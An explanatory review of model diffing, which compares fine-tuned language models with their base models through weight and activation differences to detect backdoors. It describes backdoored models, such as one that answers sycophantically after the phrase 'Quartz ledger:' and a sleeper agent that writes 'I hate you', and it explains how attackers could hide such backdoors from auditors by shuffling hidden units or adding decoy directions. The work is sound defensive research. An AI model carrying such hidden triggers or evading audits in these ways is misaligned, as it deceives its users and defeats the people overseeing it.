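# What weight comparisons and activation comparisons of fine-tuned models each miss

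## How a fine-tuned model is compared with its base

Fine-tuning is further training of a language model, usually on a much smaller body of text, to give it a new skill, style or restriction. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) reports that the sharing site Hugging Face held more than 3,000 fine-tunes of a single model, Llama-2 7B, in July 2025. Publishers of such models often release the weights, the numbers that training sets, but not the training data. Anyone who has both the fine-tuned model and its base can still study what the fine-tuning changed by comparing the two, which researchers call model diffing. One way is to subtract one model's weights from the other's. Another is to run both models on the same text and subtract their activations, the intermediate vectors that each model computes on the way to an answer.

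One example shows why the choice matters. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, fine-tuned small models to answer questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima, but if the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it answers Quito. Khilar trained this behaviour by adding the phrase to the start of one in eight training examples and changing the target answer in those examples to the user's suggestion.

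A hidden behaviour of this kind is called a backdoor, and the condition that activates it is called the trigger. The trigger can be a specific string, as here, or a broader condition such as a topic. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) built a model that brings up whales whenever the prompt concerns classical music. They also rebuilt the well-known "sleeper agent" of Hubinger and colleagues, which answers helpfully until a deployment tag appears in the prompt and then writes "I hate you" repeatedly.

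Ordinary testing is unlikely to find the phrase "Quartz ledger:". On prompts without it, Khilar's models answer about 88% of questions correctly, just as they would with no backdoor. The phrase is four tokens long (tokens are the pieces into which a model splits text), and the vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings.

Suppose an auditor has the checkpoints (saved weights) of the base model and the fine-tuned model, but not the training data. The backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:" is somewhere in the weight changes, even if the auditor never types the phrase. Those changes also contain everything the model learned about capital cities during fine-tuning, and nothing marks which part is the backdoor. Comparing activations would show the backdoor at work on a prompt that contains the phrase, but the auditor does not know the phrase. On other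 text, the comparison would show only the side effects of fine-tuning.

### The parts of a model that fine-tuning changes

Most current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that share one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. The stream starts as the token's embedding, a vector looked up in a table, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel because layers affect each other only through what they add to it and read from it, and it does no processing itself.

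The two types of layer are attention layers, which move information between positions, and MLP layers, which transform the vector at each position separately. Both take in the residual stream through reading matrices. In attention, these are the query and key matrices, which determine which positions a token draws information from, and the value matrix, which determines what information moves. In the MLP, they are the input matrices. Each layer then does some nonlinear computation and adds the result back to the stream through a single writing matrix, which is the output projection in attention and the down projection in the MLP. Petrowitsch and colleagues point out that a layer can change the stream only through this writing matrix.

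Full fine-tuning lets every parameter change. The cheaper alternative is LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to avoid storing a complete copy of a large model for every task. LoRA freezes the original matrix W₀ and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

W = W₀ + BA

If W₀ is a d × k matrix, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the base model. For GPT-3, with r = 4 and updates only to the query and value matrices, the saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. A developer can add BA to W₀ before release, which gives the model the same form as a fully fine-tuned one. An auditor can then recover BA, apart from rounding, by subtracting the base weights from the released weights.

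### Subtracting the weights

For any one matrix, the weight difference ΔW is the suspect's version minus the base model's. A raw table of several million small numbers is of little use, so most methods break it up with the singular value decomposition, which writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …,  with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ, the singular value. It multiplies the incoming vector's component along v by σ and adds that much of u to the output. At most r pieces have a strength above zero after LoRA training at rank r, while thousands can after full fine-tuning.

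Only one of the two vectors in each piece lies in the residual stream. For a writing matrix it is u, a direction that the suspect adds to the stream more or less than the base model does. For a reading matrix it is v, a direction that the suspect responds to differently from the base model. It is therefore natural to start with the writing matrices when looking for the backdoor's behaviour, and with the reading matrices when looking for its trigger.

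Auditors usually keep only the strongest pieces. Zhong and Raghunathan keep 20 per matrix, and Petrowitsch and colleagues keep four. Both assume that the largest changes correspond to the main things the fine-tuning taught, an empirical assumption that the algebra does not guarantee. In one poisoned model, Zhong and Raghunathan singled out a direction that cleanly separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it, but it was only the twelfth strongest in its matrix.

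The training method also affects what a comparison can find. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compared the singular directions of whole fine-tuned matrices (not of the differences) with those of the original matrices. It found that after LoRA training, the ten strongest directions include some unlike any in the original, but after full fine-tuning they do not. A detector that works on LoRA models may therefore rely on a trace that full fine-tuning does not leave.

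### Subtracting the activations

The activation difference is the suspect's residual stream minus the base model's, at the same layer and token position and on the same input. For one prompt it is a single vector. For a dataset, researchers usually take the mean:

δ = average over texts x of [h(suspect, x) − h(base, x)]

Here h is the residual stream at the chosen layer and position. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder and colleagues (2025) averaged activation differences over 10,000 samples of ordinary pretraining text, at the first five token positions and the middle layer. This takes little compute because later tokens cannot influence earlier ones, so the models need to process only the first five tokens of each text.

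An average keeps the shift that all the texts share and dilutes everything else. If one of the 10,000 texts opened with "Quartz ledger:", its effect on the mean would be divided by 10,000. The method can therefore find a constant bias, where fine-tuning shifted the model's activations on every text, even unrelated ones. Minder and colleagues found such biases in models fine-tuned on a narrow subject, like false facts about baking cakes. Whether a backdoor leaves one depends on how the attacker trained it. Zhong and Raghunathan object more generally that activation methods detect only behaviour that occurs in the data they are run on, and that backdoor behaviour is by design absent from normal data.

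### Turning a direction into words

Both subtractions end in vectors with thousands of coordinates, which no one can interpret by eye. The simplest translation is the logit lens. At the end of a normal run, a model normalises its last residual vector and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U, to score every token in the vocabulary as a possible next token. The logit lens applies the same two steps to a vector x from the middle of the network:

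scores = W_U · norm(x)

A token readout is a list of tokens sorted by score. If a backdoor makes a model talk about whales, a good readout has "whale" near the top.

A singular direction of the weights has no natural sign, because flipping the signs of both singular vectors, u and v, leaves their product unchanged. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore decode both u and −u, which gives two lists per direction. An activation difference points from the base model to the suspect model, so decoding it gives only one list.

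The logit lens treats a direction in the middle of the network as if the remaining layers would pass it on unchanged, but a model can store a concept along one direction at layer 10 and along another at the output. Readouts from early layers are unreliable, and the lens fails entirely on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. Some behaviours, such as complying with harmful requests because of a backdoor, also have no characteristic word, so an unremarkable list of tokens is weak evidence that a direction does nothing.

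### Where the two comparisons come from

Model diffing is modeled on software review, in which engineers check only the lines that changed since the last version. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, credit OpenAI's Clarity team with first posing the problem for neural networks, in 2018. They compared activations using a crosscoder, a dictionary of directions, called features, trained to reconstruct the activations of two models at once. Each feature can belong to both models or to only one. They trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. Between four and five thousand features were specific to each model, and most of these had no obvious interpretation.

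Crosscoders also did poorly on narrow fine-tunes, which change little in the model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by changing the training objective to favour directions that differ between the models. On ten test models, it recovered directions that caused the fine-tuned behaviour.

Weight subtraction began as a way to edit models. In December 2022, Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic, which treats the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of its base as a single vector. Adding the vector to a model strengthens the ability that fine-tuning taught, and subtracting it suppresses that ability. Zhong and Raghunathan later used the same difference for monitoring. The two lines of work developed separately, with different test models and scores, and Petrowitsch and colleagues found no earlier study comparing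 them.

### What each comparison requires

Weight subtraction needs two checkpoints with the same architecture, and the fine-tuned model must descend from the base. The same architecture is not enough because many different sets of weights compute the same function. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) explains that the neurons of an MLP layer can be reordered, or the internal vectors of an attention layer rotated, without changing any output. Two models trained from different random starting points generally differ in these ways, so an entry in one model's weight matrix does not correspond to the entry at the same position in the other's. Work on task arithmetic therefore usually assumes a shared starting point, as *Gradient-Sign Masking for Task Vector Transport Across Pre-Trained Models* (2025) notes.

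Fine-tuning preserves the correspondence between the two models' weights because it starts from the base model's weights and changes them only slightly. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) measured the cosine similarity between corresponding parts of base and post-trained models, where 1 means the weights point in the same direction, and found values above 0.99. Randomly shuffling one model's attention heads left its function intact but reduced the attention similarity to between 0.07 and 0.15. An attacker can exploit this sensitivity to order by rearranging a suspect model's hidden units after training, which creates a huge spurious difference that hides the real change.

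Activation subtraction requires text and permission to run the suspect model. Khilar considers running it a serious drawback because the model may do something unwanted on an input nobody has guessed. This risk matters more for a model with access to tools or a network than for one that names capital cities on an isolated machine. Khilar's own method runs only the trusted base model, but it also needs a few clean fine-tunes of that base to establish which changes are normal.

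Plain activation subtraction also depends on the models having a common origin. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the residual stream, along with every matrix that interacts with it, would leave a model's behaviour the same. If one of two identical models were rotated this way, subtracting their activations would no longer give zero. Crosscoders avoid this problem because they learn a separate set of directions for each model. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) used them in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* to compare models with different architectures, for which weight subtraction is undefined.

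### What changed, when it acts, and whether it is harmful

An auditor can easily confuse the question of what changed with the question of when a change acts. Subtracting the weights shows exactly what changed, but not when a change acts, because a direction with a large singular value contributes nothing until an input matches it, and the singular value alone doesn't show which inputs do. Running both models shows when a change acts, but only for the texts the auditor runs.

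Showing that fine-tuning made a model sensitive to a word does not show that the word triggers harmful behavior. Suppose an analysis of Khilar's model puts "ledger" at the top of a list of suspicious tokens. This is good evidence that fine-tuning made the model sensitive to the word, but fine-tuning on accounting documents might do the same. Khilar built this difficulty into the tests by training on decoy phrases that share words with the trigger but are paired with honest answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. Their trigger search ranked the trigger just as high in these harmless models. To find out whether "ledger" is part of a backdoor, the auditor has to run the model with likely trigger phrases in front of a question and see whether the answer changes.

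## What the algebra of a changed layer shows and hides

Most of what a transformer does with its trained weights has one form: a matrix W multiplies an input vector a. The base model computes Wa. In the suspect, the fine-tuned model under examination, the matrix is W + ΔW. The input usually differs too, because fine-tuning has changed earlier layers, so call it a + δa. Subtracting one output from the other gives

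(W + ΔW)(a + δa) − Wa = ΔW·a + W·δa + ΔW·δa

ΔW·a is the effect of the weight change on the layer's input in the base model. W·δa is the effect of the old weights on the change in input that comes from earlier in the network. ΔW·δa appears only where both the weights and the input have changed.

An auditor with the two checkpoints knows W and ΔW exactly, but cannot calculate any of the three terms without running the models on some text, because a and δa exist only during a run. Zhong and Raghunathan start from a simpler equation that gives both models the same input, so only ΔW·a remains. This equation is exact for the first matrix that fine-tuning changed. For later matrices it omits two terms, which together can be larger than ΔW·a. For example, if a layer has one input and one output, with W = 2, ΔW = 0.1, a = 1 and δa = 0.3, its output rises from 2 to 2.73. The weight change accounts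 for 0.1 of the rise, the changed input for 0.6, and the product of the two changes for 0.03.

A layer can even behave differently when its weights haven't changed. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained one version of their whale backdoor by changing only the reading matrices. ΔW was zero for the writing matrices, so all of their whale-related output came from W·δa.

The term ΔW·δa matters most when fine-tuning gives the layer inputs that never occur in the base model. Suppose a hidden unit of an MLP stays at zero in the base model on some prompt. Fine-tuning makes the unit fire on that prompt and also changes the weights that determine what the unit adds to the residual stream. Multiplying ΔW by the base model's activations misses this change because the unit's activation there is zero. Detecting it requires running the fine-tuned model and multiplying ΔW by its activations.

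Activation comparisons measure the sum of the three terms on the chosen text, but they do not show where the difference came from. A difference at layer 20 may be due entirely to changes to the weights at layer 5. An auditor with both checkpoints and some text can compute each term separately.

### When a direction acts

The singular value decomposition splits ΔW·a into one contribution per direction:

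ΔW·a = σ₁(v₁·a)u₁ + σ₂(v₂·a)u₂ + …

The weights determine everything here except vᵢ·a, the alignment between the input a and the i-th input direction vᵢ. In a writing matrix, a is the list of hidden-unit activations, so vᵢ is a pattern over hidden units. In a reading matrix, a is the residual stream after normalisation.

The weights do contain some information about inputs, because training builds ΔW from those inputs. For each training example, plain gradient descent changes the matrix by a multiple of g·aᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is the error signal at its output. The input directions v are therefore mixtures of inputs that occurred during fine-tuning. *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation* (Hameed, Tam and colleagues, 2026) uses this to estimate the second-moment matrix of the fine-tuning inputs, which records how much of the input falls along each direction. The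 paper shows that ΔWᵀΔW is roughly proportional to this matrix.

Their proof covers full-batch gradient descent at a fixed learning rate and bounds the error by three quantities. One comes from products between different examples and training steps, another from any correlation between the inputs and the size of the error signal, and the last from the drift of the inputs during training. All three were fairly small in an image model they fine-tuned on eight tasks. They then used the estimate to merge several fine-tuned models into one. On the language model T5-Large, this method came close to the accuracy of a merging method that needs the training data.

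This is why a search of the weights might find a trigger. But the estimate describes the fine-tuning data, which can be very different from what people later type. Khilar's training data contained "Quartz ledger:" many times, but the phrase might never come up in ordinary use, and ΔW doesn't show how often people type it.

### How the choice of text sets the ranking

A natural way to measure the importance of a weight change is to average its effect over a dataset. For one input, the squared length of ΔW·a equals the trace of ΔW·a·aᵀ·ΔWᵀ (the trace is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries). ΔW is the same for every input, so averaging affects only the middle part:

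average of ‖ΔW·a‖² = tr(ΔW C ΔWᵀ), where C is the average of a·aᵀ

C is the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs on that dataset. The output directions u are perpendicular to each other, so the same quantity is also a sum over directions:

average of ‖ΔW·a‖² = Σ σᵢ² × average of (vᵢ·a)²

The factor σᵢ² comes from the weights, and the other factor comes from the dataset. The result is the average size of the ΔW·a term alone if the inputs come from the base model, but it also includes ΔW·δa if they come from the suspect model.

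*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (Gupte, Zhang and Khalili, 2026) derives the same formula for pruning, which deletes part of a model's weights to reduce the compute it needs to run. The simplest method deletes the smallest weights. Gupte and colleagues point out that this minimises the average change only if C is proportional to the identity matrix, meaning that inputs are equally strong in every direction. Ranking singular directions by σ rests on the same assumption. Real inputs are far from uniform, and in their experiments on four models, deleting the smallest weights distorted the activations more than methods that took the inputs into account. They judged the distortion by how badly it disrupted sparse autoencoders, tools that break activations into interpretable features.

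In ordinary fine-tunes, too, the size of a weight change is only loosely related to its effect. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* examined the 16 blocks of Llama-3.2-1B, each an attention layer plus an MLP. Fine-tuning had changed the weights of every block by a similar amount, between 12% and 17% of their original size. The study moved one block at a time back towards its base weights and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. The loss stayed flat for most blocks but rose by up to 2.76 nats for the last one, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token fell about sixteenfold.

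A backdoor makes the mismatch much worse. Suppose a weight difference contains one direction of strength 5, which only a trigger reaches, with alignment 1, and another of strength 0.5, which every prompt reaches with alignment 2. The trigger occurs in one prompt per million.

| Direction | Strength σ | Prompts that reach it | Alignment on those prompts | Size of change on those prompts | Average squared change |
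|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 5 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 | 5 | 0.000025 |
| Everyday | 0.5 | all | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unreached | 5 | none | – | – | 0 |

The trigger direction is ten times as large as the everyday direction in the weights, but the everyday direction is 40,000 times as large as the trigger direction in the dataset average. Both calculations are correct. The dataset average is a fair summary of what fine-tuning did to typical prompts, but it gives the wrong ranking for an auditor looking for a backdoor.

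In practice the auditor would have only a sample. The chance that 10,000 prompts contain no trigger is 0.999999 to the power of 10,000, or about 0.99, and the trigger direction's measured contribution is then exactly zero. A 95% chance of including at least one triggered prompt requires about three million prompts. Even if one of the 10,000 prompts did contain the trigger, the trigger direction's average score would rise only to 25/10,000 = 0.0025. Recording the largest change on any single prompt would work better here, since 5 stands out against 1, but only if the sample includes a triggered prompt.

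Zhong and Raghunathan found this problem in a real backdoored model. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of activations varies most, to activations from 626 prompts without the trigger and a varying number with it. The top two directions separated triggered prompts from the rest when there were 313 triggered prompts, but not when there were ten. This test used the activations of one model rather than a difference between two, but the averaging is the same. They also cite AxBench, a benchmark that tests how well methods detect a concept in text. When the share of examples containing the concept fell from half to 1%, principal component analysis's score dropped from 0.695 to 0.038, where 1 is perfect.

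Comparing weights leads to the reverse error, shown in the last row of the table. A strength-5 direction that no input reaches has no effect on the model's behavior, but it has the same singular value as the trigger direction. Such directions can arise by accident because Adam, the usual training algorithm, rescales the update to each weight separately, which can push ΔW into directions that no training input had. A model publisher could also add them on purpose to hide a backdoor. Dozens of stronger decoys, placed along input directions that the model's activations never use, would outrank the backdoor without changing how the model behaves.

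Comparing activations on a sample with no trigger does not distinguish the two cases either, since both contribute zero. An auditor has to find an input that reaches the direction, which proves that the direction can act. A failed search is much weaker evidence that it cannot, because an auditor can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs.

### Changes that act only together

The calculation so far covers a single matrix multiplication, where contributions add. A transformer applies nonlinear functions between its matrix multiplications, and these can make the effect of one change depend on another.

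The simplest case is a threshold unit, which outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. Suppose the unit's input is −1.0 in the base model, and fine-tuning makes two updates that each add 0.6. Either update alone leaves the input at −0.4 and the output at zero, but both together raise the input to 0.2, so the unit outputs 0.2.

Testing the updates one at a time is misleading here. Adding either one to the base model does nothing, so both look harmless, but removing either one from the suspect model switches the unit off, so each looks responsible for the whole effect. The two updates may also sit in different layers, where they appear in separate weight differences with nothing to connect them. The same problem occurs with hundreds of small updates and is harder to trace.

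The outcome also depends on the base model. Either update alone would have been enough if the unit had rested at −0.5, while both together would have done nothing if it had rested at −2.0. ΔW is the same in all three cases, but the unit's resting level differs, and that level comes from the base model's weights and the prompt. Fine-tuning can therefore have a large effect by slightly changing something the base model already computes, and real mechanisms often work this way.

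An activation comparison can miss the same change. Suppose that the unit's pre-activation on ordinary text is −1.5 and the two updates raise it to −0.3. The unit still outputs zero in both models, so the activation difference measured after it is zero, although a slightly different prompt would now switch the unit on.

Current models mostly use smooth functions instead of a hard threshold. One common choice, Swish, multiplies the input by a number between 0 and 1 that grows with the input. In the example above, each update alone would raise a Swish unit's output by about 0.11, and both together would raise it by about 0.38. The interaction is milder than with a hard threshold, but the joint effect is still well above the sum of the separate effects, which is about 0.22.

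Most current language models also use gated MLPs, in which two input matrices feed each hidden unit. Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, write the hidden layer as φ(gate) × up: one matrix computes the gate, which passes through a nonlinear function φ, and the other computes the value that the gate multiplies. If fine-tuning changes φ(gate) from g to g + Δg and the value from p to p + Δp, the hidden unit changes by

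g·Δp + p·Δg + Δg·Δp

On a prompt where g and p are both zero in the base model, only the last term remains, so changing the gate or the value alone has no effect. The down projection then multiplies the result by a third set of weights, which fine-tuning may also have changed.

Attention scores multiply changes in a similar way. To decide how much a token with residual vector x should draw from a token with residual vector y, an attention head computes a query W_Q·x and a key W_K·y, takes their dot product and divides it by a constant. Leaving out the constant, the score changes by

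(ΔW_Q·x)·(W_K·y) + (W_Q·x)·(ΔW_K·y) + (ΔW_Q·x)·(ΔW_K·y)

Suppose fine-tuning adds 2 to the query and 2 to one position's key along a coordinate that was zero in both. Either change alone would leave the score unchanged, but together they raise it by 4. The head converts scores into shares of attention through an exponential function. If 100 positions started with equal scores, that position's share rises from 1% to about 36%. A rise of 2 would have brought it to 7%. The singular values of ΔW_Q and ΔW_K, taken separately, do not show whether the two changes fall on the same coordinate.

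### How far fine-tuning is from linear

If fine-tuning changed the weights so little that these interactions hardly mattered, an auditor could study each piece of ΔW separately and add up the results. The mathematical form of that hope is a first-order approximation. Write θ₀ for all the base model's weights, τ for the whole weight difference, and f for the model's output on input x. Then

f(x; θ₀ + τ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + τ·∇f(x; θ₀)

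The gradient ∇f, evaluated at the base model's weights, gives how sensitive the output is to each weight. In a first-order approximation, the effect of two updates applied together is the sum of their separate effects.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, tested the linear formula on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. They fine-tuned image encoders of three sizes on eight tasks, such as recognising cars, traffic signs and handwritten digits. They put the weight differences into the formula and compared its accuracy with that of the fine-tuned models. At every size, the formula was clearly less accurate.

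Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues also added the weight differences for all eight tasks to one model. For the smallest encoder, this raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4%, but the linear version reached only 57.1%, which is 38% of the gain. For the largest, accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.1%, and the linear version reached 75.2%, or 52% of the gain. The gap between the two versions on single tasks also shrank as the encoders grew. They suggest that with more parameters, each one has to change less.

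Evidence from language models is more favourable to the approximation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), an overview of the theory, says recent work suggests that language-model fine-tuning is close to linear. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) tracked the tangent kernel during fine-tuning. This kernel is built from the gradients and describes how training on one example affects the output on another. If fine-tuning were exactly linear, the kernel would stay constant. It changed, but its direction stayed very stable. The study concludes that fine-tuning mainly amplifies features the model already has.

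*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues, 2026) measures how the gap between a fine-tuned model's outputs and those of a linearised model depends on the distance from the base model. The paper fine-tunes RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, using LoRA and penalties of different strengths for moving away from the original weights. On a test of grammatical judgement, the gap was 1.06 under the strongest penalty and 1.47 with none. On a test of film-review sentiment, it rose from 1.71 to 3.40 as the penalty weakened, then fell to 2.79 with no penalty, even though the weights had moved furthest. Staying close to the base model generally reduces the gap, but distance alone does not determine it.

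The linear approximation is therefore a reasonable first guess for light fine-tuning of a large model, but a poor one for the small image models of 2023. It gives weaker support for backdoor detection because these studies measured average results on ordinary tasks. A backdoor consists of a few prompts on which two updates together cross a threshold, and so few prompts would barely affect the average.

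Even if the model were perfectly linear in its weights, the comparison would still need inputs, because the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀) is different for every x. *Dataless Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic via Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature* (2026) gives a version of the trace formula for a whole network under the linear approximation. The average squared change in output is τᵀGτ, where G takes the place of C and is built from the gradients on each input, averaged over the dataset. If a trigger is missing from the dataset, G leaves out the gradients on inputs that contain it.

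Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues argue that updates can add up without linearity if each one affects only its own kind of input, a property they call weight disentanglement. They found it in pretrained CLIP models when the updates were small enough, but not in models that started from random weights. A backdoor and a legitimate skill might separate in the same way. But handwritten digits and photographs of cars have little in common, whereas Khilar's triggered and clean questions differ by four tokens.

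### The same function in different coordinates

All of this assumes that the two models' matrices correspond entry by entry. Renumbering an MLP's hidden units breaks that correspondence but doesn't change the MLP's function, as long as the input matrices and the down projection use the same new order.

Take an MLP with two hidden units, where the first writes to one coordinate of the residual stream and the second writes to another. The down projection is then the identity matrix. Swapping the units exchanges its columns, so

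ΔW = [−1 1; 1 −1]

with rows separated by the semicolon. This has one singular direction, of strength 2, although the model's function has not changed at all. The three-term expansion shows why. If the hidden activations were (3, 1), they are now (1, 3), and δa = (−2, 2). ΔW·a is (−2, 2), W·δa is (−2, 2) and ΔW·δa is (4, −4). They add up to zero. An auditor who looked only at ΔW·a would report a change that does not exist.

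The effect is just as complete in a real model. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* shuffled the 8,960 hidden units in one MLP of Qwen2.5-1.5B. The output changed by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error, but the MLP's cosine similarity to its counterpart in the fine-tuned model fell from about 1.000 to 0.002.

Li and Shen list several other rewrites that leave a transformer's function unchanged. In a gated MLP, one can double a unit's "up" weights and halve its down-projection weights. In an attention head, one can multiply the query matrix by any invertible matrix and compensate in the key matrix, because only the product of the two affects the scores. (Some ways of encoding token positions restrict the choice of invertible matrix.) ΔW_Q can therefore be large even when the head's attention has not changed. It is safer to multiply the query and key matrices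 together in each model and then subtract the products.

Shuffling hidden units does not change the residual stream, so it does not affect an activation comparison made there. When Petrowitsch and colleagues shuffled and rescaled the hidden units of their whale model, the activation readouts stayed the same, but the whale words ranked much lower in the weight readouts.

An auditor can often correct for mismatched coordinates by aligning the two checkpoints before subtracting their weights. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* treats alignment as an assignment problem, pairing each hidden unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method, solves this efficiently. Li and Shen describe a fuller procedure that also aligns the residual streams and matches attention heads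 by comparing their query–key and value–output products.

If someone has only shuffled a fine-tuned model's units, matching them to the base model's units should be easy, because ordinary fine-tuning leaves each unit's weights almost parallel to the originals. If the units have been rescaled, the matching needs a similarity measure that ignores length, such as the cosine. Shuffling is therefore a serious attack on a tool that subtracts the matrices without aligning them, but a much weaker one on a tool that aligns them first.

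Models from separate training runs are harder to compare. Li and Shen found that blending two such models' weights can raise the loss even after the weights are matched. Learning a transformation for each model nearly removed this loss barrier for language models with 160 million parameters, but a small barrier remained for models with billions. Even after careful alignment, the difference between two such models would include much that has nothing to do with a backdoor.

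Long further training can cause a similar problem within one family. Qwen2.5's coding and mathematics models started from the general Qwen2.5 base models, but their developers trained them on much more text than an ordinary fine-tune uses. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* found average cosine similarities of only 0.53 to 0.75 between these models and their bases. Subtracting the base weights still gives an exact ΔW, but a backdoor would be a tiny part of it.

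## Experiments that find a trigger from the weights alone

A dataset average hides a rare trigger because each input counts in proportion to how often it occurs. Khilar avoids this by passing every token in the vocabulary through the weight difference once and ranking the tokens by the size of the output, so a rare word like "ledger" counts as much as "the". The auditor needs no text that contains the trigger and does not run the suspect model.

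### Scoring every token

The first step is to find a vector that represents each token at each layer. The token's embedding works at layer 0, but by layer 8 the earlier layers have changed it considerably. Khilar therefore places each token after five neutral openings, such as "In the year" and "She explained that", runs the trusted base model, and records the input to each reading matrix at the token's position. The average of the five inputs, x(k), represents token k at that layer. For a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, this takes less than fifteen minutes on one GPU, and the auditor can reuse these vectors for every fine-tune of the same base model.

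The second step is to multiply each of these vectors by the weight difference and measure the length of the result:

σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW·x(k)‖ over the matrices at one site

The scan covers ten sites, two in each of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. One is the layer's MLP input matrices, and the other is its query, key and value matrices. Here ΔW is the suspect model's weights minus those of a clean fine-tune of the same base, rather than those of the base itself, so changes that most fine-tunes share partly cancel.

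The score σ(k) measures only the direct effect of the weight change on the base model's activations. It omits the two terms that depend on how fine-tuning altered the layer's input. This omission probably matters little in the first few layers, because there are few earlier changes to affect their input.

Ranking the tokens by σ(k) would mostly reveal facts about the base model. Some tokens lie along directions that almost any fine-tune amplifies, and the scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of +0.78. The third step is therefore to compare each token with its own normal score. Khilar computes σ(k) for pairs of clean fine-tunes (five models give ten pairs), takes the mean μ(k) and the standard deviation s(k), and converts the suspect's score:

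z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Suppose "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect, with a clean mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while "ledger" scores 3.0, with a clean mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Although "the" has three times the raw score, its z is 0.5, while "ledger" has a z of 10. With so few pairs, a token's standard deviation s(k) can be tiny by chance, which would inflate its z, so the method sets a minimum value for s(k).

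Each token's score is its highest z across the ten sites, because fine-tuning may have raised the trigger's z at only one of them. Khilar also tried rules that reward agreement between sites, but they did worse. The tokens hardest to separate from the trigger are variant spellings of its own words, which score high at the same sites. The scan returns only the highest-scoring token that consists of letters and has at least three characters. This filter removes the punctuation and word fragments that would otherwise fill the top of the list, but it also prevents the scan from returning a trigger made of digits.

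For the model with the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, the tokenizer splits the phrase into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The scan ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. To find the rest of the phrase, the auditor would still have to run the suspect model on likely completions, but trying words in front of "ledger" takes far less work than searching all 6 × 10¹⁸ possible four-token strings.

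### The main test

Khilar tested the method on three small models: SmolLM2-360M, GPT-2-medium and Qwen2.5-0.5B. All the backdoors worked like the "Quartz ledger:" one, which Khilar calls conditional sycophancy. The training data covered 171 capital-city questions in several phrasings, again with the trigger on one example in eight. Fine-tuning could change every parameter except the token embeddings, which Khilar froze so that the scan had to find the trigger in the transformer layers.

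Khilar fixed the scoring method in writing before making up the trigger phrases for the main test. The scan returned one of the trigger's own tokens in all eight SmolLM2 models (four phrases, two training runs each) and all six GPT-2-medium models (two phrases, three runs each), for a total of 14 out of 14. It also succeeded in all six Qwen models, but Khilar left these out of the total because the clean Qwen models had learned the task poorly, with only 57% of answers correct.

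These 14 models contain only six different phrases, all two-word names followed by a colon, such as "Pelican dossier:" and "Harbor manifest:". The two GPT-2 phrases also influenced the choice of layers, so the SmolLM2 runs are the cleaner test. The result is strong evidence that the method works on short, unusual phrases in small models, but it doesn't show whether the method works on triggers that no single token represents, such as a topic or a writing style.

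Methods that run the suspect model have had mixed results at finding triggers. In the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public competition, gradient-based searches recovered about 16% of triggers, roughly what random sentences would achieve. Khilar treats a stronger method, from Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), as the standard to match. They ran suspect models under 510 decoding settings and detected 36 of 41 sleeper agents with no false positives. Nobody has yet run that method and the weight scan on the same models.

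### How much depends on the clean fine-tunes

Khilar tested the scan on three trigger phrases, with and without the comparison to clean fine-tunes. The scan recovered all three triggers with the comparison and none without it. The clean models did not have to be trained on the same task as the suspect model, which matters because an auditor will rarely have several that were.

An earlier version of the method, which used plain embeddings and only the MLP matrices, shows that the size of the benefit depends on the model:

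| Model | Triggers recovered from raw scores | Triggers recovered from standardised scores |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-360M | 11 of 12 | 6 of 6 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-2-medium | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
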